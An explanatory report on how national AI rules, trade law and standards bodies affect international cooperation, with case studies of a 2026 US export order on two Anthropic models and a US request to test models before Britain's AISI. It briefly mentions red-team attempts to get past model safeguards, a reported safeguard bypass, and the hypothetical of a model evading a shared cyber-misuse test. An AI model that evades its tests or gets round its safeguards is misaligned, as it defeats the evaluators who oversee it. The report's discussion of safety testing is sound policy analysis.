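# Does national AI regulation limit international collaboration on AI and cybersecurity standards?

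## How national rules, tests and international standards fit together

AI regulation consists of the laws and official guidance governments use to control how companies build, test and sell artificial intelligence systems. Almost all of it is national or, in the European Union, regional, and approaches differ considerably. *Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, compares the main ones. The EU's AI Act sorts systems into tiers of risk and puts heavy duties on the high-risk tier. China requires companies to file certain algorithms with the state and undergo security assessments. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute and relies on sector rules, state initiatives and voluntary guidance. Yet the systems under these rules have largely similar designs and training data, and companies sell them across borders.

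Governments also work together on AI, as they did earlier on computer security, and much of that work goes into standards. A standard is a published technical document, usually voluntary, that sets out how to build, manage or measure something. Since 2023, several governments have also founded safety institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced AI models. They include the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). These institutes compare methods and sometimes test the same model together. Researchers and officials disagree on whether national rules limit such cooperation. The question is hard to settle partly because each rule involves a series of decisions, and two countries can differ on any of them.

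### From a law to a test result

According to Wasi and colleagues, laws define what companies must achieve, and technical standards specify how companies show that they have achieved it. In their example, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies, in general terms, to keep personal data secure. To put this into practice, many companies used ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, which gave them risk assessments, access controls and records that an auditor could check. Because the standard was older than the law, nobody had to invent a method before the deadline.

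AI testing has no such head start. Suppose two countries, A and B, both require developers to test new models for cyber misuse, meaning a model's capacity to help someone break into computer systems, so their rules match on paper.

Two countries' laws may cover different models. Country A might include every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and country B only models sold for use in banks, hospitals or power grids. A general-purpose chatbot above A's threshold would then need the test in A but not in B. Wasi and colleagues think this problem is worst for foundation models, the large general models that other companies build products on, because the duties depend on how others use the models.

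Each law will probably refer to a standard, or let the developer choose one, rather than describe the test itself. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) sorts standards by purpose into standards for terminology, management processes, measurement, product testing and performance, and the interfaces between systems. If A chooses a management standard, the developer must show that it has a testing procedure and that somebody is responsible for it. If B chooses a performance standard, the model must stay below some score. A developer could therefore fully comply with A's rule and still have no test score to give B. In 2024, standards bodies had concentrated on terminology and were moving on to management. Standards for measurement and testing, which a cyber-misuse rule needs most, were less developed.

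Even if both countries settle on a score, two competent laboratories can get different numbers from the same model without either making a mistake. Testers might set the model a series of practice break-ins on a closed network and count the ones it completes. That count depends on how many attempts the model gets, what software it may use, how long it runs, and whether the testers first remove the safeguards that make it refuse such requests.

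Someone must then decide who sees the result. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network is partly a set of instructions for doing so, so B may classify its report while A publishes a summary. A regulator in A who learns only that the model "passed" in B does not know what the test involved.

Finally, countries differ in whether a test result has legal consequences. In country A, a bad result may block the model's release, while in country B it may lead to a private letter to the developer. This difference affects cooperation even when the scores agree, because a finding that can block a release has to withstand a legal challenge from the developer, and B did not design its test for that. A country's evaluation regime consists of who tests, when, by what method and with what consequence. Differences between national rules or tests are usually called fragmentation when they force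 developers to repeat work or leave officials with results they cannot compare or share.

### Who writes the standards

Several bodies write AI standards, and their memberships are quite different.

| Body | Who belongs to it | Its part in AI |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, usually "SC 42" | National delegations, with equal votes | The main international committee on AI, run jointly by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission |
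| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Governments, with companies as sector members; a UN agency | Preparatory groups and an annual AI summit, alongside its own standards |
| IEEE Standards Association | Engineers and companies, disproportionately American | Some 20 standards on AI and machine learning by early 2024 |
| CEN and CENELEC | National standards bodies and committees of European countries | European standards to support the EU AI Act |
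| ETSI | Companies, public bodies and researchers, from Europe and beyond | European standards for telecommunications and cybersecurity, including the security of AI |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | A US government agency | The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework; convenes American experts |
| National bodies, such as ANSI (US), BSI (UK) and SAC (China) | Varies: some are independent, some are part of the state | Organise national positions and take part in ISO |

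The international bodies work mainly by voluntary consensus. *Small Yards, Big Tents* (Kerry, 2024), a Brookings Institution study by a former general counsel of the US Commerce Department, describes market adoption as the main test of a standard. A government can then write the standard into law, which makes it mandatory for anyone who sells in that country.

Kerry counted 17 standards and reports published by SC 42 by March 2024, and the committee's catalogue had reached 37 standards by August 2025. It is still slow. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* says that the committee waits for its members to propose topics and that standards typically come up for revision every five years. It also criticises the paywall on most of the finished texts. The paper rates a grouping as broad as SC 42 high on legitimacy but low on responsiveness and expertise.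 It rates a club of the ten countries and the EU that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI safety low on legitimacy but high on the other two. These ratings are judgements, but they describe the choice fairly, since the smaller group could agree on a cyber-misuse test quickly but its agreement would bind fewer markets. The ITU also has broad membership, but critics say its procedures let weak or politically motivated proposals through, and some large American companies have left.

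The big economies also take part in these bodies in different ways. In the United States, industry leads under ANSI, and government mainly convenes and participates. In the EU, the European Commission can request harmonised standards, and companies that follow them are legally presumed to comply with EU law. Such requests account for about a fifth of standards in the EU. In China, ministries organise the work, though companies do most of the drafting. Kerry warns the United States and the EU against overreacting to China's growing presence. Participants told him that Chinese delegates were often constructive and that attempts to game the process had mostly failed. This evidence is second-hand and comes from people with a stake in the system's reputation. Kerry also warns about the US standards strategy, which reserves a leading role for government on "national security". He argues that a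 broad reading of that phrase could erode the American commitment to leaving standards to the people who use them.

### What trade law requires

The World Trade Organization (WTO) *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, or TBT Agreement, has set binding rules on WTO members' national standards and tests since 1995. It distinguishes technical regulations, which are mandatory, from standards, which are voluntary. It also covers conformity assessment, which is the testing, inspection or certification that shows a product meets a rule or standard.

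Under Article 2.4, a country must use a relevant international standard as a basis for its technical regulation if the standard exists or is nearly complete, unless it would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for a legitimate aim. Under Article 2.5, if a regulation follows an international standard and serves one of the aims listed in the agreement, other members must presume that it creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade, though they may rebut the presumption. A country that departs from international standards, or finds none to follow, must notify the other members if its regulation may significantly affect trade, early enough to take their comments into account. The EU notified its draft AI Act in November 2021. In March 2022, China objected in the WTO's committee on technical barriers to trade that the draft defined AI too broadly and gave authorities access to source code. The EU defended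 both provisions.

Article 6 requires members to accept foreign test results "whenever possible", even when the foreign procedure differs from their own, provided they are satisfied that it gives equivalent assurance. They may first want to discuss whether the foreign laboratory is competent, and they may limit acceptance to laboratories that the exporting country has designated. Because the importing country decides whether it is satisfied, Article 6 effectively requires it only to consider foreign results with an open mind. Article 6.3 encourages members to be willing to negotiate mutual recognition agreements, under which each accepts the other's results or certificates, but does not oblige them to sign any.

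Members can cite national security as a legitimate aim for a regulation (Article 2.2), as a reason to skip advance notice when the problem is urgent (2.10), and as a reason to set aside international guidance on testing (5.4). Under Article 10.8.3, no member has to supply information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests. The word "consider" leaves that judgement to the member, which could easily justify withholding, for example, a report on what an AI model can do to a power grid.

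The agreement also has gaps for AI. It covers products but not services, and a model that customers reach over the internet is hard to call a product. Go Yeong-no (2026), an official at South Korea's trade ministry, argues in a Korean-language article on the EU AI Act and the TBT Agreement that AI is part good and part service and keeps changing, while the agreement's drafters had tangible and fairly static goods in mind. Article 1.4 also excludes governments' own purchasing requirements. And when a safety institute tests a model to learn what it can do, without measuring it against a rule or standard, the test hardly fits the agreement's definition of conformity assessment, so Article 6 would give a foreign government little claim to have the result accepted.

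### How a rule can limit cooperation, and how it can help

A national rule can get in the way of common work by four routes:

- Different content. Two rules require different things, so developers repeat tests and officials cannot compare the results. This can happen without any quarrel. An article in ProMarket observes that national AI rules diverge even when they pursue the same objectives, because governments write them without a common language or set of facts.
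- Denied access. A rule keeps foreigners from the model, software or equipment that they would need in order to test or to help. Export controls, which require a government licence before goods, software or technology reach foreign countries or persons, can have this effect.
- Secrecy. Officials or companies hold the result but may not pass it on, because the state has classified it or because it contains trade secrets.
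- Exclusion of participants. A rule keeps certain organisations out of the market or the meeting because of who they are. In 2026 China complained at the WTO that the EU's revised Cybersecurity Act brought in "non-technical risks", as Third World Network reported. Better test scores would not answer an objection of that sort.

A shared standard addresses differences in what national rules require, but it does very little about other barriers to collaboration. For example, two countries can use an identical cyber-misuse test and still refuse to show each other the scores.

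National rules can also promote cooperation, most simply when a country writes a shared standard into its law or imposes a requirement at home that others then adopt. Software bills of materials, machine-readable lists of the components in a program, spread in the second way. Wasi and colleagues trace their rise to a US executive order and the purchasing requirements that followed, without a treaty. They recommend the same approach for AI. Because this approach relies on government purchasing, which the TBT Agreement does not cover, exporters who object to the requirement would have to seek relief elsewhere.

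Mutual recognition leaves each country's rules in place but avoids a second test, as the Common Criteria arrangement for security products has done since the late 1990s. It requires considerable trust in the other country's laboratories. A crosswalk is a table that matches the requirements of one framework to those of another, so that a company that has met the first can see what remains to be done for the second. It requires much less trust because nobody has to accept anything based on it. The US-EU Trade and Technology Council laid the groundwork for this kind of comparison by agreeing on terms and comparing approaches to risk assessment, which Kerry counts among its concrete results. In joint testing, institutes from different countries examine the same model together. This can expose differences in method before a legislature fixes them in law, when they are probably easiest to address.

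### The dispute over uniform rules

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists drawbacks to both coordinating internationally and not doing so. Without coordination, companies can relocate to avoid strict rules, and incompatible standards can split markets or weaken safety measures. But countries that coordinate lose some sovereignty, experiment less and may negotiate for a long time. The report doesn't settle where the benefits of coordination outweigh the drawbacks, though other writers have taken positions on this.

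Advocates of more uniformity usually start with cost. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, a report from the Montreal AI centre CEIMIA with funding from Google.org, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) describe companies that are unsure which frameworks and standards to follow, or whom to hire to check their compliance. The burden falls hardest on small firms, according to both Wasi and colleagues and the WTO's *Trading with Intelligence* (2024). None of these sources estimates its size. In the WTO report's simulations, AI adds almost 14 percentage points to trade growth by 2040 in the best case and just under 7 in a cautious one. But the two scenarios differ in how widely countries adopt AI and how productive it makes them, so the gap between them does not measure the cost of differing rules. Common standards may not help small firms, since large incumbents can capture a standard and make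 it expensive to meet, as Wasi and colleagues concede.

A second complaint is that differing rules encourage companies to move to countries with weaker ones. In United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala argues that if one country demands strict stress tests and another has lax rules, development may move to the second, and avoiding safety rules becomes a competitive advantage. He wants governments to recognise each other's core safety standards and align their laws with international ones. The mechanism is plausible, but Marwala names no developer that has moved. A company can easily escape a law based on where it trains its models by training elsewhere. But laws such as the EU AI Act apply to anyone who sells in the market they cover, so a company that relocates must still comply or stop selling there.

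Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold note that Meta and Apple delayed or withheld AI products in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. They argue that full harmonisation is unlikely, however useful it might be. They treat regulation as a game in stages. A government decides whether to regulate, companies comply or evade, the government tolerates the evasion or steps up enforcement, and companies may finally withdraw. When many governments are involved, each also wants to attract investment and protect its own industry, so it has reasons to undercut its neighbours or insist on its own approach. *AI regulation* (2025), the journal article behind this summary, describes the choice as a trade-off between two risks: arbitrage if governments tolerate loopholes, and fragmentation if they act alone to close them.

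Lancieri and colleagues expect "strategic fragmentation", in which countries seek independence in areas such as computing infrastructure and training data but cooperate selectively where alignment benefits them. Their model is stylised and gives no probabilities. The best evidence they offer is a precedent from competition law, where merger reviews converged because a single country's veto could block a worldwide deal. That convergence has lately begun to break down as governments turn to industrial policy. They also warn that countries could harmonise downwards if companies persuade enough of them to require very little, a risk that supporters of common rules tend to overlook.

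Others think variety is worth having for its own sake. AEI's *Competition in AI Regulation Essential for an Emerging Industry* argues that governments have to try several sets of rules when an industry is new, because nobody knows which ones suit it. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) extends the idea from American federalism to the world, arguing that uniform rules would end the learning that comes from different approaches, and that overlapping authorities provide a backup when one of them fails. This is a serious argument for varied testing, because if every country ran the same cyber-misuse test, a model that evaded it would go undetected everywhere. Gasser (2024), in *A Realist Perspective on AI Regulation*, grants that diversity raises transaction costs but still prefers experiment, "as long as regulators can learn from one another". That condition is crucial because two institutes with different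 tests can catch each other's mistakes only if they exchange results in enough detail to see why they differ. Variety in methods therefore works well with cooperation, but secrecy and denied access remove the benefit that defenders of variety promise.

Another argument is that national action has to come first. A government that has never tested a model has no findings to share, and one with no leverage over developers may not get to see a model before its release. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* comes close to this argument when it attributes the institutes' usefulness abroad to their in-house expertise and their status as part of government, and cites AISI's model evaluations as a source of knowledge for standards. This supports building state capacity, but only indirectly supports legislation. Britain and the United States both had institutes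 by August 2024 without a general AI statute, and developers gave them access by agreement. A statute might add permanence. President Biden's 2023 executive order directed NIST to draft guidelines for safe AI, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, within days of taking office.

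## The June 2026 US order that cut foreign access to two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from accessing the two newest models from Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had helped test the safeguards of one of them only weeks earlier. The order lasted 18 days. It is a direct example of a national rule denying access, and it shows that a government that tests a foreign company's models by agreement can suddenly lose access to them.

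### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The company offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had then approved the release (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

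On 12 June, a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to apply for a licence before any export or transfer of two of its models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). This covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

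Lutnick relaxed the order in a second letter on 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said these were US organisations. The controls on Fable 5 remained, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

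### The law behind the letter

The Commerce Department controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies through the Export Administration Regulations. New controls normally go through a public consultation, but BIS can also send a single company a confidential "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement with immediate effect. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that BIS had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

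The rules also treat some transfers inside the United States as exports. If an American company gives controlled source code to an Indian engineer in San Francisco who has no permanent US residency, the law counts this as a "deemed export" to India. The June letter covered deemed exports, so it also applied to some foreign nationals inside the United States.

In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power. The other is a regulation that lets BIS demand a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.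 Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this fear some factual basis, but it found no precedent for using those grounds to impose a licence requirement on every foreign person worldwide.

Members of Congress also questioned the process. An 18 June letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), called the order a significant new use of export control powers. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

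### Is using a hosted model an export?

Anthropic's customers send questions over the internet to a computer that Anthropic controls and receive answers, but not a copy of the model. As applied to ordinary users, the order was lawful only if that exchange counts as an export or as a "release" of technology to a foreigner.

*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that letting someone use Fable probably does not release its technology. A user never sees the model's source code, its design or its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access alone is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Commerce could reply that access gives away the technology in the end, because a rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process known as distillation.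 The essay responds that the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a program's object code, the version that a computer runs, as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, it argues, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat with Fable a release.

This comparison applies only to foreigners inside the United States. For users abroad, BIS's own record is better evidence. The bureau issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on its website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The bill suggests that legislators thought BIS lacked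 this power, although they sometimes pass a law merely to remove doubt.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, was more sympathetic to the government and called the legal framework plausible on its face. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. On his theory, a model's answer that helps someone build a controlled hacking tool might qualify as technology, and the company plainly releases that answer to the user. But he was writing on 15 June, before the text of the letter became public. The letter named the two models as the controlled items. It didn't mention particular answers or identify any controlled item that they would help someone build. Even on his theory, a ban on all foreign use makes sense only if the safeguards cannot hold back the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed.

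The order had a stronger legal basis for foreign employees who handle the weights, since both analyses accept that the weights probably are technology. But applying it to these employees could also do the most to undermine its purpose because, as Rozenshtein observes, it could lock out some of the researchers who would have to fix the problem.

Legion LegalTech, a litigation software company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. It sued in Washington on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), and argued that the order went beyond the 2018 act and that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which US sanctions law protects from control. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, citing the risks that the models "now presented", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude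 Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Because he based the withdrawal on risk, he conceded nothing about his authority, and Commerce could send another such letter.

### The security case and the reply

The government feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models to break into American systems. The immediate trigger for the order was a report by Amazon researchers, who said they had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort after it refused. An official told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

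Anthropic replied that the finding was minor and that, when it repeated the tests, weaker models already on the market, including some from competitors, could do the same things. If this is right, the order kept very little from a hostile intelligence service, which could have used one of those models instead. Anthropic added a new filter anyway. It also says that researchers at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. That would damage the government's case, but Anthropic has the most to gain from the claim.

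More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. They warned that taking advanced tools away from legitimate researchers could leave Western networks less secure. Their argument depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from such a model. Defenders can use it to find and repair flaws before anyone attacks, so a shutdown that delays attackers by two weeks delays defenders just as long. Officials could answer that an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw. Neither side published evidence that would settle which group gains more from these two models.

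They also had no common scale for rating how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal, which would apply to the companies drafting it, would score a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic hopes the scale will feed into industry-wide rules and eventually into international coordination.

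Some observers suspected that the order was meant to punish Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the defence secretary had labelled it a "supply chain risk". Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug?* notes that a federal judge found those earlier measures appeared designed to punish the company. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. But Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that, on the day of the second June letter, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of government-approved partners. Officials were therefore worried about more than one company, though only Anthropic received an export order.

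### Why allies were caught in it

The cut-off may not have been aimed at allies. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* cites reports that officials wanted Anthropic to withdraw the models entirely while they assessed the danger. A reporter's post, which Backlist carries as *New nugget in our latest story on the Anthropic Fable saga*, also suggests this. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick that the ban on foreign use meant the model could not be available, Lutnick reportedly answered, "That's the point."

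If so, the United States used export law, which restricts foreigners' access, to recall a product at home. Export law was available and fast, while no AI statute provided for a recall and the executive order of 2 June had created only a voluntary arrangement with developers. Allied users lost access partly because the United States had too little AI regulation of its own. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute, and Rozenshtein urged Congress to create one. Such a law could still shut out allies, but officials would not have to single out foreigners to stop a release.

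Britain asked for an exemption, but City AM, citing the Telegraph, reported that a source familiar with the matter saw "zero chance" of one. An administration official told the New York Post that an exemption even for a G7 ally would be "completely illogical", according to the copy of its report in Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won't let G7 access Anthropic's most advanced AI models* (2026). Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, so the refusal is reported rather than official. It is consistent with later events, though. Officials had indicated that any relief would probably apply globally, and the restrictions were lifted globally on 30 June. The only earlier exemptions went to the American organisations on Lutnick's list, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff.

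At the G7 summit in Evian, France, President Emmanuel Macron sought a way to give Europeans access as "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). Delegations raised the idea with Lutnick. A diplomatic source said in Republic World's *G7 Leaders Discuss 'Trusted Partners' Access to Cutting-Edge US AI Models* that the partners could be countries or companies. This would have been cooperation under the American rule, much like the annex in the second letter but listing foreign names.

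Other leaders concluded that they should depend less on the United States. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong, but countries would be at fault if they did not "build out and diversify" (Fortune, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*, 2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called for more "sovereign AI capability".

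### What foreign partners lost

Foreign and American users both lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) confirms that the ban also covered cyber defenders working for international partners. The listed American organisations were allowed to use Mythos 5 again after two weeks. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to the other partners in Project Glasswing, a shared defensive programme, both in the US and abroad. The order therefore let some American partners regain access before the foreign ones.

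It is far less clear how much protection they lost. Axios wrote that the shutdown had "stunted" allies' cyber capabilities, but it named no attack that succeeded and no flaw that went unrepaired as a result. The partners also lost Mythos 5 after only three days. Before that, Anthropic had given 200 institutions in 15 countries an earlier version, Mythos Preview, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026). If Anthropic's assurance about its other models covered the preview, many foreign defenders still had a slightly older tool.

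The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, started testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The June order explains at most part of that delay, because its licence requirement ended on 30 June. By then Anthropic was clearing wider access to Mythos with the US government, although no legal order required it to, and this may have mattered more.

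AISI probably lost little directly. It had finished its work on Fable's safeguards before the launch, and neither of Anthropic's statements mentions a test that AISI had to break off. But AISI's part in that work gave Britain no say in what happened next. The letter did not distinguish between a hostile intelligence service and an allied safety institute. In its post of 30 June, Anthropic promised expanded early access to new models, quick warnings about bypasses and computing power for testing as part of its partnership with the US government.

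The larger losses critics described were predictions. Key (2026), in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, feared that British companies would fall a step behind American rivals if such blocks became frequent. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) said the order could undermine the US government's own programme to boost AI exports. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, saw the order as a sign that the officials in charge no longer cared about the strategy behind that programme. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, thought that other countries' growing wish for their own AI might also hinder those exports. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Axios in *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) that some users would find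 Chinese models an attractive back-up. He also said that no other country was close enough in data centres or chips to make Washington reconsider. These fears are reasonable, because a buyer who has seen a supplier cut off once will plan for it to happen again. But 18 days is too short for any effect to show in what countries buy or build, and ministers' speeches about sovereignty are weak evidence that they will pay for it.

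Official cooperation between Britain and the United States continued. In a written answer on 3 December, *USA: Anthropic* (UK Parliament, 2026), Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore said that AISI had strong relationships with Anthropic and other developers and was still testing the most capable models before release. By then, however, AISI had met a US request to test new models first.

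## The US request to test AI models before Britain did

In September 2026, less than three months after the June licence order ended, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AISI until US officials had tested them. It reportedly dropped the request in October. This time there was no licence requirement and no stated penalty for refusing, but the request fit an evaluation regime that the United States had built over the summer. That regime lets the US government test models before other early testers and keeps its tests secret.

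### What the June executive order set up

Federal officials had arrangements to test AI models before the summer. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that in May the government announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and updated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, added a process led by security agencies. Trump had planned to sign a more ambitious draft on 21 May but rejected it hours before the signing, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

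The order appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to create a secret test and a voluntary procedure for developers.

The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the US signals intelligence agency) and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) must first develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring method. The agencies must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model has reached it, after consulting officials including the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. The Commerce Department, which runs CAISI, has only a consulting role. Officials may share the assessments with developers and researchers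 "as appropriate", but the order does not mention sharing them with allied governments.

Under the voluntary procedure, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access on terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property. The developer can also work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

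The order gives the US government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it "to other trusted partners". Many accounts inaccurately describe this as up to 30 days before public release. Under the order's wording, the US government comes before every other early user. AISI would come after American officials if it counts as a trusted partner, and otherwise the order doesn't provide for it. The order doesn't tell developers to withhold models from AISI, but a company that followed this sequence would do so for up to a month.

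The order's section on frontier models also does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model, so a company can legally skip the review and launch. The law firm Ropes & Gray nevertheless calls the scheme "a voluntary framework with mandatory implications" in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), and points to the arrangements it creates, including the NSA's benchmarks and a government-managed review window.

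### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the detailed framework for this procedure by its August deadline. A White House official confirmed this on 3 August but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, officials went through the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Companies that were not invited did not learn what it contained. The White House still had not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

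People briefed on the meetings described parts of the framework to Axios. It covers closed models, whose weights are not released, that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. Officials from several agencies share the review. During it, the model is kept in a high-security environment, few employees may use it, and logs record who does. The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This exclusion matters little to foreign testers, because they can examine an open model as soon as it is released and need the developer's cooperation only for closed ones.

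Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to their public version as possible. This helps accuracy, because late training and new safeguards can change what a model does, but it leaves little time for anyone else to test the model before release. Suppose a developer plans to launch on 31 October and hands over a nearly finished model on 1 October. If American officials use the full 30 days, AISI gets the model on launch day. To give AISI two weeks, the developer would have to postpone the launch to mid-November, or US officials would have to finish in about half the time. A developer with competitors close behind has a strong reason not to wait. A rule that puts one government first can therefore prevent the second from testing before release, even if nobody intends that.

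The secrecy also left allies unsure of their status. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. The EU declined to comment and Britain did not respond.

In the United States, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, Forlini reported. Some in the industry worried that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew little about, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). A coalition of groups from left and right called for the framework to be published, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026).

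The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act. In September the government gave it 132 pages of records, which disclosed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the group that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

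In October a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began considering the wider question of how the government should handle the most advanced AI. It grew out of an accord that Trump signed with AI executives in September and called "morally binding". The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027, as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. At its first meeting it commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, on biological and other dual-use risks, and on control of the models, but did not discuss new laws or rules. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, will run its working group on the accord. Cairncross's office made the September request about British testing,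 so the people behind that request will also help shape the arrangement that replaces it.

In November it emerged that staff at the Commerce Department's testing centre, apparently CAISI under a new name, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said this raised concerns about the centre's independence. Foreign governments have less reason to rely on the centre's test results if they suspect political influence.

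### How AISI lost early access

AISI, which Britain set up in 2023, has no such regime to support it and relies on developers' consent. Bloomberg describes it as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body.

On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the decision had caused concern in Whitehall and at AISI (cited in Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). British officials feared a wider "protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

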